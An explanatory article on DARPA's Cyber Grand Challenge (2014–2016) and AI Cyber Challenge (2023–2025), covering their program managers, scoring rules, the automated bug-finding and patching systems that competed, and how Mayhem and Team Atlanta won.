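# Who led DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge, and what came of them

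## Who ran the two challenges, and what did they set out to do?

The Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC (2023–2025), were public contests for computer systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research for the US military, organised both. Mike Walker launched the first contest and ran it to its final. Perri Adams created the second, and Andrew Carney took it over within its first year and ran it to its end. All three were DARPA program managers, who propose, design and run research programmes for a limited term, and all three had a background in competitive hacking.

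Walker wanted the Cyber Grand Challenge to produce a first generation of prototypes, and he gave them deliberately simple software to work on. For the AI Cyber Challenge, Adams and Carney wanted tools that would work on the code hospitals, banks and utilities already run.

### A flaw, a proof and a patch

A program might ask for the user's name and set aside memory for 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to make it check the name's length. A 500-character name would fill that space and overwrite whatever is stored next to it, crashing the program. An attacker who chooses the 500 characters carefully may be able to take control of the machine. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make software misbehave. The 500-character name is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), because anyone can enter it and see the program crash. The patch is a line of code that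 rejects names over 64 characters. Removing the name box would also stop the crash, so the rules of both contests required a patched program to keep doing its job.

If the program's maintainers do not yet know about the missing check, it is called a zero-day because they have had zero days to fix it. Zero-days are a poor basis for scoring because nobody knows how many there are to find. Organisers therefore plant their own flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities. Carney told Federal News Network in 2024 that the AIxCC organisers made altered copies of real open-source projects, inserted flaws, and then tested the patches the competing systems produced.

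A machine can look for the overlong name by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and seeing which ones break it. Fuzzing takes little computation and would find this flaw in moments, but it does badly when only rare inputs reach the flaw. If the program copied the name only when its first eight characters matched a certain code, a purely random generator would hit the code about once in 18 billion billion tries, since each character has 256 possible values. Symbolic execution can find the code by treating the characters as unknowns, collecting the conditions for reaching the copying step, and solving them like equations. It struggles with large programs because the number of routes through a program can double at every branch. By the time of AIxCC, the teams also had large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text and code, which they used to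 read programs, craft inputs and write patches.

Both challenges were competitions between cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), programs that find software flaws, prove they exist and patch them without human help.

### What a program manager decides

DARPA gives its program managers unusual freedom. *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021) describes the job, which Kathleen Fisher held from 2011 to 2014. She later headed the Information Innovation Office, where Walker, Adams and Carney all worked. A manager thinks up a program and pitches it to the agency's leaders in a thirty-minute presentation, followed by thirty minutes of questions. The pitch must explain how much the work will cost and which mid-term and final "exams" would show whether it has succeeded. If the leaders agree, the manager writes the call for proposals, picks the research groups and supervises them.

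DARPA program managers can serve only for a limited time. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* gives the term as two years, with a possible extension to four. Fisher gave six years as the maximum and mentioned that managers' badges show when their terms expire. Walker liked the pressure. In a paper on the agency's culture, DARPA (2016) quoted him calling the time limit "the heart of the whole thing" and saying it pushed managers to "build the prototype warts and all".

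In an ordinary programme, the manager funds research groups before they have done the work. A prize contest lets the agency pay for results and lets in people no selection panel would have thought of. DARPA (2025) cites "the power of competition to drive innovation" as its reason. Both contests combined an open track for anyone who could field a system with up-front money for selected entrants. In March 2024, DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each to build their AIxCC systems (DARPA, 2024), but three of the seven finalists, including the eventual winner, Team Atlanta, were not among them.

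The model was DARPA's own series of races for driverless cars. No car in those races was fit for public roads. The Department of War's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity* reported Walker's remarks at the 2016 final about Stanley, the car that won in 2005. He conceded that Stanley could not drive on streets or handle traffic, but said it had earned its place in the Smithsonian by "redefining what was possible". He asked the audience to judge his machines in the same way.

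### Walker and the Cyber Grand Challenge

According to his biography in *Machine vs. Machine*, a 2015 conference talk, Walker served on red teams before he joined DARPA. Red teams attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. His teams at the Intrepidus Group, a security firm, tested American financial and energy infrastructure. He also helped develop a vulnerability scanner, and he both played in and designed capture the flag (CTF) contests, in which teams of hackers defend their own software and attack that of others. The best-known CTF takes place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

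Walker joined DARPA in January 2013, and DARPA (2013) announced the Cyber Grand Challenge on 22 October that year. Defenders needed days to patch a newly discovered flaw, and he wanted automation to turn "zero-day" into "zero-second". Shortly before the final, he told reporters that understanding unknown flaws and reacting to them was still "entirely manual" (Pellerin, 2016). He planned to have machines play capture the flag, the game human experts already used to measure their skill. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official archive, describes the result as the first all-computer capture-the-flag tournament. DARPA staged the final alongside DEF CON.

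The near-term goal was modest. Walker wrote in *Machine vs. Machine* that the first generation of systems could not compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend working networks. The systems needed "a league of their own", with software written for the contest.

Walker was near the end of his time at DARPA when the contest finished. On stage in 2016, he credited Peiter Zatko, the hacker known as Mudge, with starting a tradition of hackers serving as DARPA program managers, and he invited the audience to apply to succeed him. He then went to Microsoft Research, where, according to Microsoft's *Mike Walker*, he became a senior director and built a fuzzing platform for software developers and a prototype that inspects cloud machines' memory for signs of intruders.

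### Adams and the AI Cyber Challenge

Adams came from the same community and was one of the organisers of the DEF CON CTF. DARPA's *Perri Adams* lists a computer science degree from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, government work at Boeing and Two Six Technologies, and work as a technical adviser to DARPA research programmes. RSA Conference's *Perri Adams* dates the appointment as program manager to 2022.

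On 9 August 2023, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, DARPA (2023) announced AIxCC with Adams in charge. The argument for a second contest was that, since Walker's, AI had become much more capable and modern life had come to depend on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. DARPA cited a Linux Foundation estimate that such code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks. Adams wanted to defend it "at scale". The contest would therefore use real projects instead of purpose-built ones like Walker's, and finalists would have to publish their systems as open source to receive their prizes.

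Carney later stressed repair, telling Federal News Network that automated patching had lagged behind automated discovery. He said that a widely used project may lack the people to deal with many reported flaws. A tool that only finds flaws adds to such a project's workload.

A contest on this scale needed partners, and AIxCC had more of them than its predecessor:

- DEF CON hosted the semifinal and the final, as it had provided the setting for Walker's final in 2016.
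- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied technology and advice. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their language models, or $50,000 per team.
- The Open Source Security Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation, advised on making the challenges realistic and the results usable by maintainers.
- The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds health research, joined on 21 March 2024. As DARPA (2024) reported, it committed $20 million to rewards for the top performers and to moving the technology into medical devices and hospital IT.

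The AI companies equipped the contestants, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) says they would also design some of the challenges.

### From Adams to Carney

Carney took over from Adams as program manager between December 2023 and July 2024. DARPA's podcast *The AI Cyber Challenge* (2023), dated 20 October, identifies Adams as program manager, and Adams still held the post when registration opened on 14 December. By 17 July 2024, when DARPA (2024) published its plans for the semifinal, Carney was program manager and Adams was special assistant to the agency's director.

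DARPA's announcements and staff biographies give no reason for the change. It looks like routine rotation, because a two-year term that began in 2022 would have ended in 2024, and Adams moved to another post inside the agency. ARPA-H's arrival may have influenced the choice of successor, since Carney already worked there, having joined in July 2023 according to ARPA-H's *Andrew Carney*, but this is an inference from dates. Nothing suggests a quarrel. The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* shows that Adams and Carney announced the semifinal winners together in August 2024.

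Carney had earlier worked at DARPA as a contractor and technical adviser, on automated program repair among other things, and then held a research post in the cybersecurity group of the bank HSBC, according to DARPA's *Andrew Carney*. He too had played and organised CTF contests. He was a program manager at DARPA and ARPA-H at the same time, and he was still in charge of AIxCC in September 2025, a month after the final, when he appeared in the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). Adams had left DARPA by then. The NDSS Symposium, a security research conference, lists Adams as a fellow at Dartmouth College's Institute for Security Technology Studies and an adjunct professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

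### Dates and prize money

| Date | Event | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2013 | DARPA announces the Cyber Grand Challenge | |
| 2014 | The contest opens | |
| 3 June 2015 | 24-hour qualifying round for places in the final | |
| 4 August 2016 | Final in Las Vegas, with seven teams | $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 |
| 9 August 2023 | DARPA announces AIxCC | |
| 11 March 2024 | Seven small businesses win start-up prizes | $1 million each |
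| 21 March 2024 | ARPA-H joins | $20 million commitment |
| 9–11 August 2024 | Semifinal at DEF CON; seven teams advance | $2 million each |
| August 2025 | Winners announced at DEF CON | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

The Cyber Grand Challenge's three cash prizes totaled $3.75 million. Microsoft's biography of Walker describes it as a $58 million contest, which would make the prizes about 6% of the cost. DARPA had also planned from the start to pay some of the teams under contract and to buy the problem sets and visual displays.

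AIxCC offered far more prize money than the Cyber Grand Challenge. Its start-up awards ($7 million), semifinal ($14 million) and final ($8.5 million) add up to $29.5 million, the total DARPA (2024) gave after the semifinal. DARPA had already published that figure in December 2023, before ARPA-H joined, so the health agency's $20 million cannot all have been in addition to it. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the two agencies added $1.4 million at the final for teams that integrated their systems into software used in real infrastructure, including hospitals.

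The $2 million first prize in 2016 went to Mayhem, a system entered by the company ForAllSecure rather than by Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA's audited results (2016) name ForAllSecure as its developer. Carnegie Mellon says that three of its alumni founded the company in 2012, and *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) traces the team to more than a decade of research at the university. David Brumley, one of the founders, was both ForAllSecure's chief executive and a Carnegie Mellon professor when it won, according to the company's press release, *CMU-spinoff ForAllSecure wins $2 million top prize* (PR Newswire, 2016). Brumley returned to DEF CON in August 2025 on the organisers' side, listed as scoring adviser in the AI Cyber Challenge's stage schedule.

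## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge work, and why did Mayhem win?

Mayhem built a lead in the first 38 rounds of the 96-round final, then broke down. It still won because the scoring rule gave an idle machine almost as many points as its rivals earned by working. DARPA wanted machines that patch software quickly, but several finalists lost points by patching too freely.

### DECREE and the qualifier

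When a program sends data or asks for more memory, it makes a system call to the operating system. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call. Symbolic execution runs a simulation of the program, so its users must first describe what each call does. DARPA spared the contestants most of this work with DECREE, a stripped-down system built on Linux. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) lists DECREE's seven calls, none of which could open a file: they let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and get random numbers.

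DECREE also reduced the head start of teams that already had tools for ordinary systems. The contest programs came as binaries, the machine code a computer runs, without human-readable source code.

According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*, 104 teams registered in 2014 and 28 reached the qualifier on 3 June 2015. Their machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Any input that crashed a program counted as a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Together, the teams fixed all 590 flaws the organisers knew about. Seven teams reached the final, and each received $750,000 to prepare.

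The security company Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 programs, the second-highest number, but came ninth and did not qualify because its patched programs ran slowly. DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could tune a system to them. According to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the company expected its patches to add at most 33% to processor time in the median case, but DARPA measured 76%. The company had estimated its score at 106, enough for second place, but its official score was 21.36.

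### The final and its scoring rule

On 4 August 2016, the seven machines, each with 64 servers, competed on a ballroom stage in Las Vegas. An air gap separated them from outside networks, and data could leave only on Blu-ray discs moved by a robot. Their builders could watch but not intervene. Lunge Technology's archive records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. Organisers numbered the rounds from 0 to 95, so some accounts give the total as 95. The machines worked on 82 programs overall, usually 15 at a time.

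Each machine ran its own copy of every program. It could replace its copy with a patched one and send PoVs against its rivals' copies. In the final, crashing a program no longer counted. A PoV had to be a working exploit that either took control of where the program went next, as an attacker would to run hostile code, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped design. For each program in each round, a machine's score was the product of three terms. DARPA's brochure for the final multiplied the result by 100:

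**score = availability × security × evaluation × 100**

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a patched program failed tests of its normal behaviour, or if it used over 5% more time or memory than the original.
- **Security** was 2 if no rival exploited the machine's copy in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
- **Evaluation** was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine exploited. Exploiting three of them gave 1.5, and exploiting all six gave 2.

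The maximum was therefore 400 points, the figure Lunge Technology also gives.

When a machine patched a program, the organisers took that program offline for one round so that rivals could inspect the new version for remaining flaws. The program's availability score was zero for that round, and because the scoring terms were multiplied together, the machine also lost any points for attacking others through that program.

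Suppose a program has ten rounds left and a machine can produce a perfect patch for it:

| The machine's choice | Do rivals have an exploit? | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Leave the program alone | No | 10 × 200 | 2,000 |
| Patch it at once | No | 0 + 9 × 200 | 1,800 |
| Leave the program alone | Yes, and use it every round | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
| Patch it at once | Yes, but the patch stops it | 0 + 9 × 200 | 1,800 |
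| Leave it alone and exploit three rivals | No | 10 × 300 | 3,000 |
| Leave it alone and exploit all six | No | 10 × 400 | 4,000 |

Patching loses a machine 200 points at the start and saves 100 for each round of attack it prevents, so it raises the score only if the attack would have lasted more than two rounds. A machine that is already exploiting all six rivals through the program loses 400 points when it goes offline, so the case for waiting is even stronger.

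The machines exploited only 20 of the 82 programs. Patching the other 62 could only lose points, except where a new patch performed better than a flawed earlier one. Price and colleagues conclude that patching only after a successful attack would have produced higher scores.

In the qualifier, the organisers tested every patch against their own PoVs, and a machine that left a program unpatched scored nothing for it. They dropped those tests in the final because they expected their PoVs to stop working once machines began replacing the programs. Without them, a machine that did nothing could earn 100 or 200 points per program in every round.

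### How Mayhem found and patched flaws

Mayhem began as a research tool at Carnegie Mellon University. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues used the original version to exploit 29 vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows programs (*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*). For the contest, ForAllSecure added a fuzzer, automatic patching and a way to decide when to use the patches.

The first step was lifting, which translates machine code into a simpler language that analysis tools can handle. A single machine instruction can do several things at once, and lifting separates them. The instruction that ends a function, for example, becomes one statement that fetches an address from memory and another that jumps to it. An overlong name entered as input can overwrite that address and let an attacker choose where the program goes next.

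Mayhem then looked for flaws with its symbolic executor and a fuzzer called Murphy. Defense One (2016) quotes Brumley as saying that the two shared "interesting" test cases, meaning inputs that reached new code, through a database. For example, if a program copied a name only when the name had a certain prefix, the symbolic executor could supply the prefix and the fuzzer could then try thousands of endings.

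Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, credits fuzzing with 67% of the bugs Mayhem found and symbolic execution with 33%, counting only the technique that made the final discovery. Brumley says the fuzzer often succeeded because symbolic execution had first reached a promising part of the program, so these figures understate what symbolic execution contributed.

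Mayhem could reuse the same equations to turn a crash into an exploit. The original design adds the attacker's requirements to them, such as a jump to an address the attacker chooses. Any input a solver finds that satisfies all of them is an exploit.

Mayhem made two kinds of patch. The first, hardening, added general protections whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw. One such protection, a stack canary, places a known value next to the address that an overflow would overwrite and stops the program if the value changes. When Mayhem found a bug, it could also add a safety check at the bug's location in the code.

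As soon as a program arrived, Mayhem began generating regression tests, which record how the original behaves so that a patched version can be compared with it. Mayhem ran each candidate patch through these tests and measured its speed and memory use. Brumley explains that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, keeping the flawed original could be better.

The last step was deciding whether to deploy a patch. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a ForAllSecure podcast, team leader Alex Rebert explains that Mayhem checked for signs that an attack was under way or likely. For instance, if Mayhem found a bug within seconds, it deployed the patch because rivals would probably find the bug too.

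The team also tried to get its rivals to waste a round on patching. When Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent them the crashing input anyway.

### How a broken machine won

In *the only winning move* (2016), the pseudonymous analyst fuzyll compiled the totals below from the score files DARPA released. *Communications of the ACM* gives the same totals for the top three. The table also includes fuzyll's estimate for a hypothetical machine that never patched or attacked anything.

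| Place | System | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| – | Imaginary idle machine | – | 258,500 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| 4 | Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| 7 | Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

Only two of the seven finalists beat the idle machine's estimated score. That estimate may be too high, because some exploits that failed against patched rivals might have worked against an unpatched machine.

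Mayhem spent much of the final nearly idle. Nighswander (2017), a member of its team, says in *CGC Wrapup Video* that it exploited 11 programs while it was working and began to degrade around round 30. It fell behind in processing incoming data and eventually sent answers for rounds that had already ended, which the organisers' system rejected. The team suspected a failing disk in the main database but never established the cause.

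Mayhem normally sent at least some decoy traffic, so its builders noticed when its network traffic stopped and asked to reboot it. The organisers paused the game, found no fault in the hardware or the contest system, and refused. Walker explained that the contest required full autonomy and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail". The team assumed it had lost.

The round-by-round scores show why it had not. In round 22, Mayhem earned 3,219 points, when an idle machine would have earned 2,400. By the end of round 37, it was 11,927 points ahead of where an idle machine would have been and 8,829 ahead of Xandra. Over the remaining 58 rounds, it scored 385 fewer points than an idle machine would have. Xandra, which was still working, closed the gap by only 823 points.

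Rebert gives the same two reasons: a strong start and a scoring rule that made inactivity a good strategy when exploits were rare. The breakdown also stopped Mayhem's own attacks, so there were fewer exploits that could hit an unpatched machine.

Working machines could seriously harm their own performance. Computerworld reported that one of Rubeus's patches used so much processor time that it slowed the other programs on the same server. Rubeus later removed the patch, leaving the vulnerability open. This may explain why Rubeus fell from 3,103 points in round 17, when it was almost level with Mayhem, to 744 in round 27.

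Mechanical Phish was arguably better at hacking than Mayhem. It exploited 15 programs, four more than Mayhem, and *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) reports that rivals exploited fewer of its programs than any other finalist's. A dozen people had built it in about three months.

Its patches mostly added general protections, but some were traps. One used a bug in QEMU, a common tool for simulating computers, to freeze any rival that tried to analyse the patched program in QEMU, and it also froze the organisers' display.

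Shellphish lost its points through strategy. A few hours before the start, the team chose to deploy every patch as soon as it was ready and fast enough. Afterwards, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recalculated the score under other strategies:

- **Patch only after finding an exploit:** 271,506 points, enough to win.
- **Never patch, but keep attacking:** 267,065 points, enough for second.
- **Do nothing at all:** 255,678 points, enough for third.

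The last figure is lower than fuzyll's because Shellphish assumed that once anyone had exploited a program, the attacks would continue in every later round. Even so, a system that did nothing would have scored 1,226 points more than Mechanical Phish actually did.

Selective patching still helped, adding 4,441 points compared with never patching, while patching everything lost 12,613. The simulated win is less certain because it beats Mayhem's total by only about 0.5% and assumes that the other machines would have behaved the same way. The team acknowledges that nobody knew beforehand how few programs the machines would exploit.

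The scores are also a poor measure of how hard individual flaws were. The organisers had included recreations of famous ones, and Zurier reported that six of the seven machines patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003. Six also patched a version of Heartbleed, a flaw that had exposed secrets on web servers. One machine proved a version of a notoriously difficult bug in the mail program Sendmail, which researchers had used as an example of what automated tools could not find.

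The machines also found flaws that nobody had planted. Chris Eagle (2017), one of the scoring designers, counted unintended vulnerabilities in at least 5 of the 20 exploited programs. Most of the flaws the machines found were stack overflows, the same family of flaw as in the overlong name example.

### Mayhem against human hackers

As the winner, Mayhem also earned a place in the human capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, which began the next day. The contest's organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge format, including DECREE, so that a machine could take part. In DARPA's results announcement, Walker said, "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

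Mayhem came last of 15 teams in the 2016 DEF CON CTF. *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), published by the organisers, LegitBS, gives it 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP). The organisers corrected these scores because they had failed to rerun the teams' exploits in later rounds of the contest as promised.

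Brumley, who was also PPP's faculty mentor, stresses that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days, and LegitBS says it pulled ahead of human teams many times. But the gap of less than 2% between the bottom two teams is weak evidence that Mayhem had nearly matched expert hackers, because the format gave points for leaving working programs alone and the people were playing on a system designed for machines.

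Brumley described a case in which a PPP player suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second, because it could track a combination of branches and program states too complicated for a person to follow. Brumley thought people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

Shellphish could combine human and machine play because it was the only team to qualify for both contests. It gave Mechanical Phish its human players' inputs to each program, which the system used as starting points for its own search. Someone who understood a program's purpose could reach code deep inside it, and the machine could then try many variations on that person's inputs.

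According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, Mechanical Phish found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities by building on human input, including some it could not have found alone. Shellphish finished tenth, with 78,044 points. The team later proposed reversing the usual division of labour, so that the machine would run the analysis and assign people the small tasks it could not do.

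## How did the AI Cyber Challenge work, and what did its finalists achieve?

In the AIxCC final, seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in real open-source software, and patched 43. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, mainly because its system kept working to the end while its nearest rivals' systems stalled.

### Real code instead of toy programs

Unlike the Cyber Grand Challenge, AIxCC gave contestants source code, taken from real C and Java projects. The smallest in the final was libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads photo metadata, and the largest was Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines.

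Older analysis tools worked poorly at that size. Team Atlanta had hoped to save time by using existing symbolic execution tools, but even the best of them needed substantial engineering first. LLMs offered another approach. A model can read the code that handles a file format and write a short script that generates valid files, which a fuzzer making random changes would rarely produce.

The systems also no longer attacked one another. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), explains that each system worked independently on the organisers' copies of the projects. Those copies came with harnesses, small programs that feed an input to one part of a project, and a crash through a harness was enough for a PoV. A system that did nothing would have come third in 2016, but in this contest it scored no points.

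### The 2024 semifinal and its two faults

The Record counted 39 teams in the semifinal, while later analyses give 42. Their systems worked on altered copies of five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and the text-extraction tool Apache Tika. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, put the number of planted flaws at 59. The systems found 22 of them (37%) and patched 15 (25%), 11 in C and four in Java. Team Atlanta's system also found a real bug in SQLite. Theori, which built RoboDuck, reported in *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) that the system took first place.

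The organisers hid the flaws in each project's change history. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) describes a large starting version followed by a series of smaller changes, each with at most one planted flaw. A system had to prove that a flaw existed and identify the change that introduced it.

In *SoK*, a systematic analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) identify two design faults in the semifinal. First, a team could get credit for a patch only if its own system had produced a PoV for the flaw, which penalised systems good at repair but weak at discovery. In the final, the organisers instead tested patches against all teams' PoVs. Second, every project needed its own laborious set-up. The final instead used the common format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects.

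Zhang and colleagues had access to the organisers' database and spoke to all seven finalist teams, but their group includes members of Team Atlanta, two other finalist teams and Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest with DARPA. ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta paid for the work.

### How the final worked

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The round had 48 scored challenges from 24 projects, with 40 planted flaws in C code and 23 in Java. Most of the flaws were new imitations of old bugs, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data.

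In 16 of the challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, called delta scans, it received a proposed change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. Up to eight challenges could run at once.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the points:

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---:|
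| PoV | 2 |
| Patch | 6 |
| Correct verdict on a bug report | 1 |
| Bundle | 7 |

The bug reports imitated the output of automatic code scanners, and some were false. Teams used bundles to show which PoV, patch and report belonged to the same flaw. A bundle earned half the combined value of the PoV and the patch, plus up to three points for matching them to a report. A wrong match turned the bonus into a penalty.

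The points for PoVs, patches and verdicts fell steadily over time, to half their full value at the deadline. Suppose a system proves a flaw 1.5 hours into a six-hour challenge, patches it at the three-hour mark and bundles the two correctly. The PoV earns 1.75 points, the patch 4.5 and the bundle 3.125, for a total of 9.375.

The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy factor, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct:

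**accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴**

The system in the example has made three correct submissions. Wrong ones would reduce its score as follows:

| Wrong submissions | r | Accuracy factor | Points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 9.38 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.974 | 9.14 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.938 | 8.79 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.684 | 6.41 |

An occasional mistake therefore lowered the score only slightly, while repeated guessing lowered it a lot. A second patch for a flaw the system had already fixed counted as wrong. Patches that failed the project's own tests earned no points but didn't affect accuracy, because developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test.

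A patch also had to stop every PoV that any team or the organisers had produced for the flaw. For example, a patch that rejected only 500-character names would fail if another team had crashed the program with a 300-character name. This brought back a little of the old rivalry, as the company's system could choose to submit PoVs that might break other teams' patches, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*.

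### Three ways to use language models

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built Atlantis, which combined several systems. Separate groups wrote bug finders for C, for Java and for both languages, using different methods so that one failure would not stop the rest. Atlantis ran several fuzzers in parallel, along with symbolic execution and LLM agents, which are models that choose their own next steps and use tools. Eight patching agents with different designs worked on repairs. In the incomplete logs that Kim and colleagues analysed, the bug finder for both languages accounted for 84 of 118 verified PoVs. Its designers had taken a cautious approach, avoiding special modifications when it compiled a project.

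Trail of Bits, which had missed the 2016 final, entered Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used LLMs only where ordinary tools fell short. LLMs wrote Python programs that generated promising inputs, which a fuzzer then used as starting points. For patches, one agent diagnosed the cause, another chose a strategy, a third wrote the code and a fourth studied failed attempts. The company thought mid-tier models would be good enough for such narrow tasks, but Buttercup was the only finalist to spend more on LLMs than on computing.

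RoboDuck relied on LLM agents from start to finish, with fuzzing as a backup. The security company Theori built it with a team that included Tyler Nighswander and other veterans of the winning Mayhem team. The system collected suspected bugs from LLMs and from Infer, a program that examines code without running it (Theori, 2025). Around 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms.

RoboDuck filtered out false alarms in two stages. A model first estimated how likely each report was to be real, at about $0.001 per report. An agent then investigated the top 20%, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, that comes to $1,010, compared with $5,000 for the agent to investigate them all. RoboDuck sent the reports that passed to its proof-of-vulnerability (PoV) and patching agents at the same time, so it could have a patch ready before it had proved the flaw existed.

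Submitting such unproven patches was risky. Team Atlanta disabled the option in Atlantis, while Theori allowed up to two unproven patches for every one backed by a PoV.

### Why Team Atlanta won

The table shows the scores and spending that Zhang and colleagues report, along with patch counts calculated from their accuracy rates. "Penalty" is the number of points lost to the accuracy factor.

| Team | Score | Penalty | Correct patches | Spending |
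|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Stability explains most of the gap. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup scored little after the third and RoboDuck little after the fourth, while Atlantis scored in all seven. The likely cause was Wireshark, which appeared in the third phase. It had 47 harnesses, each taking up 20.9 gigabytes once compiled, so a system without careful disk management could run out of space. The logs are too incomplete to confirm this.

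The timing made the stalls damaging. Wireshark had 12 planted flaws, more than any other project, and ordinary fuzzing could find most of them. The organisers had meant it to test patching and the ability to tell similar bugs apart. A system that was still running could score many points there without being unusually good at finding flaws.

Other teams lost points to simpler failures. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory, after which the system produced only PoVs for a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. 42-b3yond-6ug's system earned 70.1 points for PoVs, second only to Atlantis, but a bug in submitting patches limited it to 14.2 points for repairs. Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish in 2016, set its model budget incorrectly and spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available.

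Atlantis failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. Before the contest, its code also skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, so that it wouldn't patch harnesses by mistake. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names, which could have stopped Atlantis from patching anything. The team fixed the code, and later found that none of the projects in the final had such a name.

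Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because its submissions were more accurate. Without penalties, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. The two systems produced almost the same number of correct patches, but RoboDuck submitted 43 wrong ones and Buttercup five. Theori lost points through bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably because RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Its rule for speculative patches was not reckless in itself, since two wrong guesses in the worked example above lost less than 3% of the points.

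### What the published totals mean

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. The number of flaws found stayed at 54, so the correction raised the success rate from 77% to 86%. Reports written soon after the contest, including Team Atlanta's, still use 70.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected total but says teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 flaws they patched were actually 68% of all those planted and 80% of those found. The semifinal figure of 25% is also a share of all planted flaws.

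| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched, as a share of all planted flaws | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The systems clearly improved, but the two rounds used different flaws, and the final corrected rules that had kept some good patches from scoring in the earlier round. The totals also combine every team's work. Kim and colleagues credit Atlantis, the most successful system, with finding 43 flaws.

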